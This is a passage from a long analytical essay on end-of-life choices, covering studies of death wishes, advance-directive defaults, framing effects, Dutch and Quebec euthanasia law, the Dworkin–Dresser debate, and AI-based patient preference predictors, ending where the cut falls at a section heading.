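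Briggs, Ward and Kenny (2021), in *The 'Wish to Die' in later life*, used interviews with 8,174 people aged 50 or over. In the first round, 279 of them (3.5%) said that in the last month they had felt they would rather be dead. Of the 222 who were interviewed again two years later, 160 (72%) no longer reported the feeling. Among people who first reported it in the second round, almost the same share later stopped reporting it.

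A quarter of those who had stopped reporting the wish reported it again at a later interview, so "no longer reported" does not mean that the wish had gone for good. Each interview also covered only one month out of about twenty-four, so a wish could come and go several times without appearing in the data.

The wish seems to become more persistent the longer it has lasted. Of the people who could be interviewed again, 28% still reported it at the next interview. Among those who had reported it twice, 35% did so a third time, and among those who had reported it three times, 54% did so a fourth, though that last group had only 13 people. Seven of the original 279 reported it in all four rounds, and another 73 were lost to follow-up after last answering yes. This is probably because the first group included many people in a bad period and a few with a lasting wish, and each round removed more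 of the former.

About 60% of people who reported a wish to die had significant depressive symptoms, compared with 8% of everyone else, but only 32% had ever received a doctor's diagnosis of depression. Among people whose wish disappeared between the first two rounds, the share who felt lonely fell from 59% to 40%, compared with a fall from 81% to 79% among those who kept the wish. Depressive symptoms fell by 44% in the first group and 5% in the second.

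These figures can't show whether people stopped wanting to die because their depression lifted, or whether something else, such as a new friendship or less pain, caused both changes. Either way, a wish to die is a strong reason to check for depression and treat it. But we can't assume depression explains every such wish, since 40% of the people who reported one did not have significant depressive symptoms.

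Some death wishes do last. Hartog, Zomers and colleagues (2020) surveyed older Dutch people who had a persistent death wish without being severely ill, in *Prevalence and characteristics of older adults with a persistent death wish*. Elzinga, Zomers and colleagues (2022) compared people who had wished to die all their lives with people whose wish came later, in *Lifelong versus not lifelong death wishes in older adults without severe illness*. Estimates of how common death wishes are vary between studies, and *Understanding death wishes in later life*, a review, attributes much of the variation to differences in definitions and in the period people are asked to recall.

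Other wishes to die may depend on a condition that comes and goes. *The state of transience, and its influence on the wish to die*, an interview study of patients with advanced disease, found that the wish could disappear when a patient's situation improved and return when the same circumstances recurred. One patient had told their wife that it was not worth going on living if the strong, constant pain did not stop. If doctors then relieve the pain and the patient wants to live, the preference may not have changed. The patient may have wanted all along to die if the pain continued and to live if it stopped, and an AI that recorded only "wants to die" would miss that condition.

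TILDA's researchers said their findings should inform Irish legislators, who were then considering a bill to allow assisted dying for people with terminal illnesses. The findings show that a single statement is weak evidence of a settled wish. But telling an interviewer that you have recently felt you would rather be dead is not the same as asking a doctor to help you die, and a request may reflect much more thought. Many terminally ill patients also don't have two years to find out whether the feeling will pass.

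### Keeping the choice open

Doctors sometimes deal with this uncertainty by offering a time-limited trial of treatment. They agree beforehand how long to try a treatment such as ventilation, perhaps a week, and what improvement they hope to see. At the end of that time, they review the results with the patient, or with a surrogate who decides for her if she can't. If the treatment has not helped enough, they stop it and keep her comfortable.

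A trial is worthwhile if what the patient might gain outweighs what she has to go through to find out. Suppose Ruth measures everything in months of good life. A week on the ventilator is as bad for her as losing two months. She has a 20% chance of recovering to a life she wants, worth B months. There is a 70% chance that she doesn't improve, in which case the doctors stop and she dies. In the remaining 10% of cases she survives without the ventilator, but in a condition she would have refused, which she considers as bad as losing 24 months. Compared with refusing ventilation and dying now, the trial is worth:

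0.2 × B − 0.1 × 24 − 2 = 0.2B − 4.4 months

This is positive if B is more than 22 months. Ruth should accept the trial if she could expect five good years after recovering, which would make it worth 7.6 months to her, and refuse if she could expect only one.

Now suppose the doctors could not stop the ventilator, and the 70% of patients who didn't improve had to spend a long time on it. Ruth considers that as bad as losing another year, so the treatment's expected value would fall by 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 months, and she would need to expect more than 64 good months to accept it. Being able to stop the ventilator makes the treatment reasonable for many people who would otherwise be right to refuse it.

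A trial of treatment can still limit the choice, though. If Ruth starts to breathe on her own but is left in the condition she dreaded, there will be no ventilator to withdraw. Families may also find it harder to stop a treatment than never to start it, so a trial can continue past its agreed end. Both problems are reasons to write down the end date and the signs of failure before treatment begins.

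Waiting before acting on a wish to die can be judged in a similar way. Suppose a patient has T days left and waits d of them to see whether her wish passes. If it does, she gains T − d days she wants, and if it doesn't, she has lived through d days she didn't want. If a wanted day is as good as an unwanted day is bad, and the waiting days count for nothing when the wish passes, then waiting is worthwhile when the chance that the wish will pass is greater than d/T.

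For a patient with twenty days left, waiting two days is worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that she will change her mind, but waiting two weeks requires more than a 70% chance. For someone with twenty years left, a 1% chance is enough to justify waiting even two months. Most people in the Irish study were much closer to her situation than to the dying patient's, and most of those reached again no longer reported the wish, so the case for waiting and offering them treatment is very strong.

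If severe pain makes each unwanted day three times as bad as a wanted day is good, the dying patient needs at least a 25% chance of changing her mind to justify the same two-day wait. Relieving her pain in the meantime makes the wait less bad for her and may also show whether the pain was the reason for her wish.

### What AI companies tell their assistants to do

People also tell chatbots that they want to die. Anthropic has published a protocol for these conversations, under which its Claude models should respond with empathy, refer the person to trained help and encourage them to contact people they trust. In the company's consumer app, a separate system checks for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with crisis services for the user's region. The banner also appears for some fiction and for people who are worried about somebody else.

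In December 2025, Anthropic reported how well its models followed this approach. Claude Opus 4.5, then one of its newest, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved a clear risk. In longer test conversations, where people reveal their situation gradually, it responded appropriately 86% of the time, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. The longer tests also checked whether the model asked clarifying questions and avoided refusing or revealing too much.

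OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an October 2025 revision extended the section on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania, and added examples in which the model acknowledges a user's feelings without reinforcing false or harmful ideas. Earlier that month, the company had also trained ChatGPT to recognise distress better and direct people to crisis services where appropriate. Under further rules in effect since December 2025, models should encourage users aged 13 to 17 to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk.

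OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. According to the company's announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the document now centres on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Some of these values can conflict when a user asks about assisted dying. Respect for human agency favours giving a competent adult accurate information about a lawful choice, but harm minimisation favours caution in case she is in a crisis.

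Neither Anthropic's protocol nor its December 2025 report mentions assisted dying. OpenAI's announcements of its revisions don't either, though they summarise the rules only briefly. Where assisted dying is lawful, a terminally ill patient may want to know who is eligible, how long the process takes and whether she can withdraw. She might ask calmly after months of thought, or on the worst night of her illness. Her words could be the same either way, and an assistant that sees only one conversation has no earlier answers to compare them with.

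Referring her to other people is therefore a sensible rule, because a nurse or a daughter can ask again tomorrow. But giving her only a crisis line number would not answer a question about the law. An assistant could explain the law and its safeguards, tell her which doctor to speak to, and ask whether her pain is under control and how long she has felt this way. If she says she has felt this way only since last night, or that she may act on it now, getting immediate help matters more than finishing the explanation.

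## Advance directives, their default options and the later self

An assistant talking to a dying patient can suggest that someone ask her again tomorrow. Once she can no longer decide, doctors have to rely on what she said earlier, often only on a form. She may have filled it in years before, and its layout may have affected her choices.

### Forms with a box already marked

For *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013), Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues recruited 132 outpatients in Philadelphia with incurable chest diseases, mostly lung cancer and chronic lung disease. They randomly gave each patient one of three versions of a legally valid advance directive. One version had options already marked to make comfort the overall goal and refuse treatments such as feeding tubes. Another had options marked to make life extension the goal and accept those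 treatments. The third had no options marked. Patients could cross out a marked option and initial a different one, and the researchers showed them how.

A larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), used the same three kinds of form with 515 seriously ill patients at 20 clinics in Pennsylvania. The table shows how many of those who returned a completed form chose comfort as their goal.

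| Version of the form | 2013 trial (94 patients) | 2020 trial (264 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort already marked | 77% | 64% |
| Nothing marked | 61% | 49% |
| Life extension already marked | 43% | 38% |

Defaults also changed choices about single treatments. In the 2013 trial, 54% refused a feeding tube when the form had refusal already marked, compared with 26% when it had acceptance marked. The effect also appears where patients lean towards life-extending care. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports a similar experiment with Chinese cancer patients, in which 66% chose life-extending care when the form had it marked, compared with 33% when the form had comfort marked.

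Many patients in Pennsylvania never returned their forms. If we count all of them as not choosing comfort, the gap between the two marked versions shrinks from 34 to 19 percentage points in the 2013 trial and from 26 to 12 in the 2020 trial. Halpern and colleagues consider this method heavily biased against finding an effect, since some of the missing patients must have preferred comfort.

The printed marks changed what patients chose but had no measurable effect on what happened to them. Over a median of 18 months in the 2020 trial, patients in all three groups spent similar numbers of days out of hospital, and their quality of life, hospital costs and place of death didn't differ either. A directive only takes effect once the patient can't decide, and even then doctors usually talk to the family. An AI that applied directives promptly and literally would remove those checks, so a printed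 X could influence care much more than it does now.

### What it means to leave the mark in place

Suppose that some patients choose comfort whatever the form looks like, some never choose it, and the rest keep whichever option is already marked. The forms were assigned at random, so each group should contain a similar mix of these patients. In the 2013 trial, 43% chose comfort even when they had to cross out life extension, and 23% did not choose it even when it was already marked. That leaves 34% who kept the marked option. The same calculation for the 2020 trial gives 26%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

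Most patients therefore seem to have had a preference strong enough that the default did not change their choice. The patients it did sway are harder to interpret. They may have had a weak preference or none, or they may have taken the marked option as advice from people who knew more.

In the 2013 trial, 61% of people whose forms had no option marked chose comfort, 18 points more than the 43% who would choose it on any form. So about half of the people who follow defaults chose comfort when there was no default, and the 2020 figures also give about half. People with no preference might well divide like this, but so might people with weak preferences, if half of them leaned each way.

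Halpern and colleagues have better evidence about trust. After patients returned their forms, a researcher phoned them, explained how the versions differed, read their choices back and asked if they wanted to change anything. Two of the 95 patients chose to reconsider. One changed only the person who would decide for him, and the other never sent back a new form. If patients had kept the default because they thought a doctor recommended it, more of them should have had second thoughts when they learned it had been assigned by chance.

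Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preferences about end-of-life care. The telephone call supports this less than it seems to, because by then the signed directive had itself become a default. Changing it meant completing another form and finding two witnesses or a notary, and some patients had probably already told their families their decision. A fairer test would have given patients a blank form and made them choose again.

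Thinking harder doesn't seem to help patients either. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* describes a trial in which researchers had some seriously ill hospital patients answer on instinct and encouraged others to deliberate. The two groups made similar choices in all four scenarios. Perhaps the patients had no preferences for deliberation to reveal, or perhaps they already knew what they wanted. As with the kidney experiment, we can't tell which from their choices alone.

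An AI can give the same mark different weight depending on which form it appears on. Under the simple model above, everyone who chose comfort on the life-extension form in 2013 really preferred it. Of those who chose it on the comfort form, only 43 in 77 (56%) did, and the others would have accepted life extension if the X had been next to that option instead. A scanned directive that records the choice without the original layout loses this information.

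### Counting survivors and counting deaths

Defaults influence even people who understand the options, and wording can affect whether people understand them. For *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation.

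Some participants read how many of 100 patients would survive with surgery or radiation. With surgery, 90 would survive the treatment, 68 would be alive after a year and 34 after five years. With radiation, the numbers were 100, 77 and 22. Other participants read the same outcomes as deaths, which were 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Surgery is riskier at first but better after five years. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that 75% chose surgery when they read about survivors and 58% when they read about deaths, and that the wording also affected doctors' choices.

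McNeil and colleagues thought that the difference between 0 and 10 deaths feels larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors. Macchi and Zulato suspected a simpler cause, that readers don't realize the deaths are running totals. The 32 deaths by the end of the first year include the 10 during surgery, and a reader who adds the totals together gets 108 deaths for surgery and 101 for radiation. Readers wouldn't add up the survivors, because the 68 people alive after a year are obviously among the 90 who survived surgery.

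To test this, they repeated the experiment with Italian students, then rewrote the question for some of them so that it gave only the new deaths in each period (10, then 22 more, then 34 more).

| Participants | How the question gave deaths | Chose surgery after reading about survivors | Chose surgery after reading about deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNeil and colleagues | Running totals | 75% | 58% |
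| 150 students | Running totals | 81% | 20% |
| 90 students | Running totals | 64% | 22% |
| 90 students | New deaths only | 73% | 71% |

With the clearer wording, the framing effect almost vanished. In another experiment, 430 people all read about deaths, and 52% of those given running totals said the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% of those given counts of new deaths. Many who chose radiation after reading the running totals said they did so because it was better in the long run, although it was not.

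Most of these participants wanted to live longer, and one of the descriptions misled them about how, so they did not have two conflicting preferences about surgery. Misreading may explain less of the original result, which was much smaller than the Italian one. Another team still found a framing effect after separating the deaths by period, though with only 54 people. Even so, misreading is easy to check for. Before an AI records Ruth's refusal of an operation, it could ask her how many patients out of 100 she thinks would be alive after five years.

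### A Dutch request for euthanasia in dementia

Even a directive written entirely by the patient can be hard to interpret. Dutch law allows a doctor to end a patient's life at her request if she is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement and the doctor meets several other conditions. If she can no longer express her will, a request she wrote while competent can replace a spoken one.

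In October 2012, doctors diagnosed a Dutch woman with Alzheimer's disease. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home before she died, and the woman was determined to avoid this. *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen, 2022) compares the two requests she wrote. In the 2012 request, she wanted euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband, while she was "still somewhat competent". In January 2015 she changed the timing to "when I consider the time right" and added that it should happen at her request. She still wrote that she did not want to enter a nursing home for people with dementia.

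During 2015 she told her family doctor several times that she would want euthanasia if she had to go into a home. She often told her family that she wanted to die, always adding "but not now". By January 2016 the doctor judged that she could no longer decide about euthanasia, and soon afterwards she moved into a nursing home in The Hague.

Her behaviour there gave conflicting evidence about whether she wanted to die. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019) quotes the trial court's description of a frightened, angry woman who wandered the corridors day and night and hammered on the doors until her hands hurt. She said up to twenty times a day that she wished to die. But when the nursing home's doctor asked if she wanted to die, she answered more than once that it was not yet bad enough, and another doctor who visited found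 her cheerful.

The nursing home's doctor consulted the family and two independent physicians, who agreed that the case met the legal conditions. On 22 April 2016 the doctor secretly put a sedative in the woman's coffee. The woman, who was 74, did not know she was about to die. She pulled back when the doctor inserted the drip, and later tried to sit up. Her family held her down while the doctor finished giving her the lethal drugs.

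Five bodies then reached different conclusions. The euthanasia review committee found the written request too unclear to rely on and thought the doctor should have stopped when the patient moved. A disciplinary board reprimanded the doctor, and an appeal board reduced this to a warning. Prosecutors charged the doctor with murder in the first criminal case under the 2002 euthanasia law, but a court acquitted her in 2019. The court reasoned that if the patient had wanted euthanasia only while she could still choose the moment, her written request would have had no purpose.

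On 21 April 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal and cancelled the warning. According to the summary by the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020), the written request must specifically cover the situation in which advanced dementia prevents the patient from expressing her will, and she must be suffering unbearably at the time of euthanasia. Doctors may interpret the request using other evidence of what she intended, such as her conversations with her family doctor. They may also sedate her beforehand if she might react unpredictably. But they must refuse if her words or behaviour show that her actual condition doesn't match the one she described.

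Under the ruling, a competent patient withdraws her request for euthanasia if she clearly says she no longer wants it. Once she has lost competence, the same words no longer withdraw the request automatically, but become evidence about her condition that a doctor has to weigh. The woman's "Not now" could have been a refusal, a wish to wait, or a habitual phrase she no longer understood. The nursing home's doctor told the disciplinary board that she would have gone ahead even if the patient had said no. The board objected that people with dementia can still refuse euthanasia.

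Buijsen criticises the Supreme Court for relying on parliamentary papers from two decades earlier and never mentioning the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights. He also points out that nobody established why the woman changed her request in 2015. She may have wanted to keep control of the moment for as long as possible, or to prevent anyone else from choosing it for her. Asking her at the time who should decide if she no longer could would have settled more than the four years of litigation did.

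Such cases are rare. Buijsen counts 947 reported cases of euthanasia in people with dementia from 2012 to 2019, of which only 14 relied on a written directive. In the others, the patient could still ask for euthanasia. Later in 2020, in *Judgment 2020-118*, a review committee applied the Supreme Court's ruling to another patient with advanced dementia and found that her doctor had acted with due care.

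### Quebec's advance requests

Quebec has allowed advance requests for assisted dying since October 2024. A person whose serious, incurable illness will take away her ability to decide can, while she still has it, set out the conditions under which she wants to die. Before clinicians carry out the request, she must also appear to be suffering unbearably, and they must respect a refusal even if she no longer understands her request.

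Sandra Demontigny, who is 46 and whose short-term memory is failing, has signed such a request. She told CKOM, a Canadian radio station, that one of her conditions concerns her ability to remember her children. This condition is easier to check than "when I consider the time right", but somebody still has to decide whether forgetting a name for an afternoon is enough. She also may not notice when she has lost this ability.

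The news digest The Gentle Light reports that more than 2,100 advance requests have been approved since October 2024. Approval means that a request is on file, and many of these people can presumably still decide for themselves. Assisted dying is already common in Quebec, where it accounted for 7.9% of all deaths in 2024–25, according to *How Quebec has influenced medical assistance in dying across Canada* (Desautels, 2026). Nearly all of those patients would have made ordinary requests, since advance requests were legal for only the last five months of that period.

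Quebec's law on advance requests has been harder to use because Canada's Criminal Code requires patients to be capable of consenting immediately before an assisted death. Quebec's prosecutors issued guidance to reassure clinicians, but some remained reluctant because they feared being charged, according to *Annonce d’Ottawa sur l’aide médicale à mourir* (2026), a statement by AQDMD, which campaigns for the right to assisted dying. On 7 October 2026 the federal justice minister, Sean Fraser, announced that the government would introduce a bill to decriminalise advance requests. AQDMD expects the change to give Quebec's clinicians legal certainty and to let other provinces pass similar laws.

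### Dworkin's case for the earlier self

Both Quebec and the Netherlands avoid the hardest case, a contented patient who earlier asked to die, by requiring the patient to be suffering. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2020) write in *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* that patients who seem content or happy cannot qualify. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a contented patient's earlier wishes should still count.

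In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described a few years earlier. She read mystery novels but seemed to turn the pages at random, painted the same simple picture again and again, and enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. The student thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks what should happen if Margo, while competent, had signed a document asking that, if she became demented, she not be treated for any life-threatening illness she then developed, or even that she be killed.

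His answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are in experiences that feel good, such as eating a sandwich in the sun. Critical interests are in what a person believes makes her life a good one, such as raising her children well or staying independent. A man who neglects his children may enjoy himself and still have a worse life by his own standards. Critical interests can also outlast a person's awareness of them. Most people, for example, care about what happens to their families after they die.

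Dworkin then argues that autonomy is valuable because it lets people shape their lives according to their own convictions. Margo can no longer do this because, although she has preferences about lunch, she can't form a view of her life as a whole. Nothing she says now is an exercise of autonomy that could replace her earlier decision, so that decision stays in force. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy. He allows that doctors might have other reasons to treat her, but thinks that treating her would override her autonomy.

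One objection is that the younger Margo didn't know what she was refusing. Healthy people who imagined dialysis misjudged how it would feel, and they are probably no better at imagining dementia. Dworkin can reply that Margo's directive need not be a prediction about how dementia will feel. Asscher and van de Vathorst, who receive funding from the Dutch right-to-die association NVVE, describe people whose nightmare is to sit happily watching children's television, and telling these people they would enjoy it doesn't address their fear. Dworkin's reply works only for people who considered that they might be happy, and many directives express only a fear of being miserable.

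### Dresser's case for the present patient

The American legal scholar Rebecca Dresser answered Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people plan their lives as a coherent story and want to protect its ending. Many take life as it comes, and some would prefer whatever keeps them comfortable. She also points out that competent patients often revise their choices as they learn what an illness is like. A binding directive holds patients to their earlier choices after they have lost the ability to revise them.

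Dresser also draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that memory, character and intention connect a person to her future self, and that these connections can weaken. If almost nothing connects Margo to the woman who signed, it is less clear why that woman should decide whether Margo lives. Someone who rejects Parfit's view can still accept Dresser's main claim that doctors and courts should attend to the patient in front of them. Margo can still enjoy her days or suffer through them, and she is the one who would lose the rest of her life, but she no longer cares about her past convictions.

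The argument about identity has implausible consequences if we take it literally. If Margo were a different person, her savings would belong to somebody else and her husband would be caring for a stranger. No directive about dementia could be valid, including one asking for every possible treatment. Asscher and van de Vathorst note that the Dutch courts treated the earlier and later patient as the same person, because advance directives would otherwise make no sense.

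Dresser's main claim still stands, but Dworkin's supporters have another reply. People with dementia may have lost the ability to hold values, rather than acquired new ones that compete with the old. In that case they can feel comfort or distress, but they have no later opinion to set against the earlier one. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputes this for the middle stages of the disease. She argues that some patients who can't plan or remember much still care about things such as helping other people or being treated with respect, and that this is enough to give their present wishes some authority. If she is right, Dworkin's view applies mainly to patients in the later stages.

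Asscher and van de Vathorst side with Dworkin and would follow a directive for euthanasia even when the patient shows no sign of suffering. They expect that doctors would probably protest if Dutch law changed to allow this. Before the case reached court, 220 Dutch doctors declared in newspaper advertisements that they would never end the life of someone unaware of what was happening.

### An AI that holds the directive

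Suppose Ruth recovers from her pneumonia and, at 71, writes a new directive in which she refuses any treatment that would prolong her life, including antibiotics, if she develops dementia and no longer knows her family. At 82 she is in this condition. She hums in the garden, enjoys her meals and doesn't remember the directive. Then she develops pneumonia again. The doctor asks the care home's AI, which holds her records, what Ruth would want.

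On Dworkin's view, the AI should recommend comfort care without antibiotics, even if she was happy last week. But it would first have to establish that the directive expresses her convictions. It would need evidence that she was competent and understood the options. It would also need to know whether she wrote the refusal herself or left a printed X in place, because precedent autonomy gives no authority to a default. Conversations in which she explained her reasons would be stronger evidence than the form.

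On Dresser's view, the AI should ask whether treatment would be good for Ruth as she is now. Antibiotic tablets would probably give her more months of pleasant life with little burden, so it should recommend them. It might recommend against a ventilator, which would frighten someone who couldn't understand why it was there. The AI could still use the directive as a clue to what distresses her. It would also need to observe her over many days, because a patient who is calm for only a fifth of her waking hours would still seem calm on about one short visit in five.

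A compromise is to act only when the earlier wish and the present condition agree, as Dutch law requires for euthanasia. This is a sensible rule for ending a life, because if the two conflict, the doctor can leave things as they are. Someone who dreaded a contented dementia may then get the ending she tried to prevent, but the alternative is to kill a person who seems to be enjoying her life because of a document she can't explain or withdraw. The rule doesn't settle whether to treat Ruth's pneumonia. Giving antibiotics overrides her directive and withholding them may end a life she enjoys, so somebody has to set another default for such conflicts, one that Ruth has no chance to cross out.

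Before applying Ruth's refusals of treatment, the AI should check whether she had contented dementia in mind when she wrote them. If she wrote that she would refuse antibiotics even if she seemed happy, she considered this situation, and Dworkin's argument applies fully. If she wrote only about her mother's misery in a nursing home, she was not refusing the life she has now, so her directive gives little reason to withhold a simple treatment. The AI should show the doctor and Ruth's surrogate the passage it relied on so they can judge whether it read her correctly. Better still, an AI that helped her write the directive at 71 could have asked what she would want if she turned out to be happy.

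## AI systems that predict what a patient would choose

The care home's AI had a directive to read, but most people never write one, and even a careful directive may not cover the illness a patient ends up with. In those cases, doctors usually ask a surrogate, often a spouse or an adult child, what the patient would choose if she could still decide. A patient preference predictor is a statistical or AI system that estimates that choice. Researchers have proposed such systems since 2007, partly because surrogates are often wrong.

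### How often relatives guess right

The usual benchmark is the accuracy of surrogates, who predict a patient's choice correctly about 68% of the time. The figure comes from a review of 16 studies, described in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007). The studies put 151 hypothetical scenarios, such as a coma after a major stroke, to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation, and surrogates separately predicted the patients' answers.

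Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than the next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand did not help. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had talked to the patient about her preferences were considerably more accurate. The review also found that agreement between surrogates and patients ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

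A surrogate who knows the patient well may do no better than someone who knows only what most people want. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule based on American opinion surveys. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that she refuses it otherwise. The rule takes no account of who the patient is, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are well above the surrogates' average of 68% across studies, probably because these scenarios were easier than average.

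### From a population to one person

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed predictor in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted to survey large numbers of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and treatment preferences. A statistical model would then use the answers of people similar to an incapacitated patient to estimate what she would choose.

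Critics objected that even an accurate prediction of this kind would fail to respect the patient as an individual. If 80% of retired teachers would accept dialysis, the model might predict that Ruth, a retired teacher, would accept it too, though her own reasons played no part in the prediction.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded with *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. The paper begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her through a tube. To build the proposed predictor, known as P4, developers would fine-tune a general language model, or train it further, on S's own emails, messages and posts, perhaps with her medical records or her answers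 to earlier questions about treatment. Her family could then ask the model what she would have chosen. Earp and colleagues want the answer to inform surrogates rather than replace them, and they would prefer people to choose in advance which of their data the model may use.

### How good the Swiss prototype is

The first working predictor based on machine learning used survey answers instead of personal messages. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people. One model was trained on demographic facts, a second on information a hospital would probably have on file, and a third that also drew on personal values and preferences. Each model predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models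 did better than the participants' own partners.

To judge that figure, we need to compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) analysed data from 1,469 people aged 58 or over in the Swiss part of the same survey and found that 65.2% wanted resuscitation. The two samples may differ slightly. The figure for partners comes from a discussion of the study on the podcast Code & Cure, in *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*.

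| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Best model | 70.6% |
| Always guessing that the person wants resuscitation | about 65% |
| Partners | about 58% |

The best model is therefore about five percentage points more accurate than the simplest possible guess and makes about a sixth fewer errors. Partners seem to have done worse than that guess, but many of them said they didn't know, which is more useful in a hospital than a confident mistake. In a different Swiss survey, reported in Swissinfo's *Swiss overestimate survival chances after resuscitation*, 80% of respondents wanted resuscitation. An accuracy of 70% would have been poor there, because always guessing yes would have been right for 80% of respondents.

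Accuracy also gives equal weight to two very different errors. Out of 1,000 people like those in the Swiss survey, 652 want resuscitation and 348 don't. Always guessing yes gives 348 people a treatment they would refuse, and denies it to nobody who wants it. A model that is right 70.6% of the time makes 294 errors. If 100 of these errors deny resuscitation to people who want it, the other 194 give it to people who don't, which is 154 fewer than always guessing yes. Fewer than eight of the 100 people denied resuscitation would probably have lived, since under 8% of 70-year-olds in Switzerland survive resuscitation outside a hospital. Whether the model is an improvement depends on how bad an unwanted resuscitation is compared with a lost chance of survival, which accuracy doesn't measure.

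Most people who answered the Swiss question badly misjudged that chance. Only 9.3% correctly put it at 25% or lower. Those who did were about 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after adjustment for age, health and other differences. If correcting everyone else's estimate made them 18 points more likely to refuse too, the share who wanted resuscitation would fall from 65% to about 49%. The link may not be entirely causal, because people who dislike the idea of resuscitation may have read more about it. But Meier and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which most people declined resuscitation after learning the odds.

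A model trained on the original answers learns to predict choices people made with false information. Researchers who tried to build a resuscitation predictor for a university hospital described a similar problem on a BMJ blog. They had to decide whether it should predict the instruction in a patient's file or the one she would have wanted there. If 65% of uninformed people want resuscitation and 49% of informed people do, a predictor could become more accurate about uninformed people while becoming a worse guide to what informed people want.

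Language models have reached similar scores with far less data about each person. Tina Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy after seeing a sample of earlier answers. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten and then levelled off. But a model can reach this accuracy by learning what the average patient wants. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues point out in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that the earlier work used data from people with similar preferences, so it did not show whether the model could identify someone who differs from the rest. Even the Swiss models relied most on demographic facts such as age and sex, according to Code & Cure, though one also had information about people's values.

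### How changing answers limit accuracy

Choices are also harder to predict when they are unstable. In the kidney experiment described earlier, people changed between 6% and 20% of their answers to repeated questions. Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict the participants' choices. They identified unstable participants as those who often changed their answers to repeated pairs of patients and for whom models fitted to separate sessions made different predictions. Error rates were 5% to 16% higher for these participants than for stable ones, and rose over time.

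These preferences were about other people's survival, and participants may have cared less about their answers than they would about decisions on their own treatment. But they also didn't have to imagine being much older or sicker, so preferences about one's own death could be either more stable or less stable than these.

Suppose a system reproduces the answer on every patient's form perfectly, and 20% of patients would answer differently by the time of an emergency. The system is then right about 80% of them, and more data about what they said on the form can't improve this. If it makes mistakes about the form as well, and these are unrelated to who changes their mind, its accuracy in the emergency is:

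a × (1 − c) + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the system's accuracy on the recorded answers, and c is the share of people whose answers change. The second term counts people whose first answer the system got wrong but who later switched to the answer it had predicted.

| Accuracy on recorded answers | If 10% change | If 20% change | If 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70.6% | 66% | 62% | 58% |
| 90% | 82% | 74% | 66% |
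| 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% |

The studies of seriously ill patients suggest that 20% is not an extreme assumption.

Whether this limit harms patients depends on why their answers change. In the earlier example, patients' real views never change, but each patient has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer at each interview. A system that repeated their first answers would match 82% of their second answers. A system that knew their real views would match only 90%, even though following it would give every patient what she wanted.

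If people really change their minds, the score on old answers overstates how good the system is. To beat the limit, it would have to predict the changes. If healthy people who refuse ventilation usually accept it once they are ill, a system could learn to predict that someone who refuses it now will accept it later. But training that rewards the system for matching the form would count this prediction as a mistake. Dworkin would also object to acting on the prediction, because that would override Ruth's decision in favour of a change of mind she might never have had.

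Some researchers allow for instability in people's answers when they report accuracy. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in which a language model used interviews to predict people's attitudes. The model matched people's answers about 85% as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the model would have been right about 68% of the time.

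### Predicting an answer or finding one

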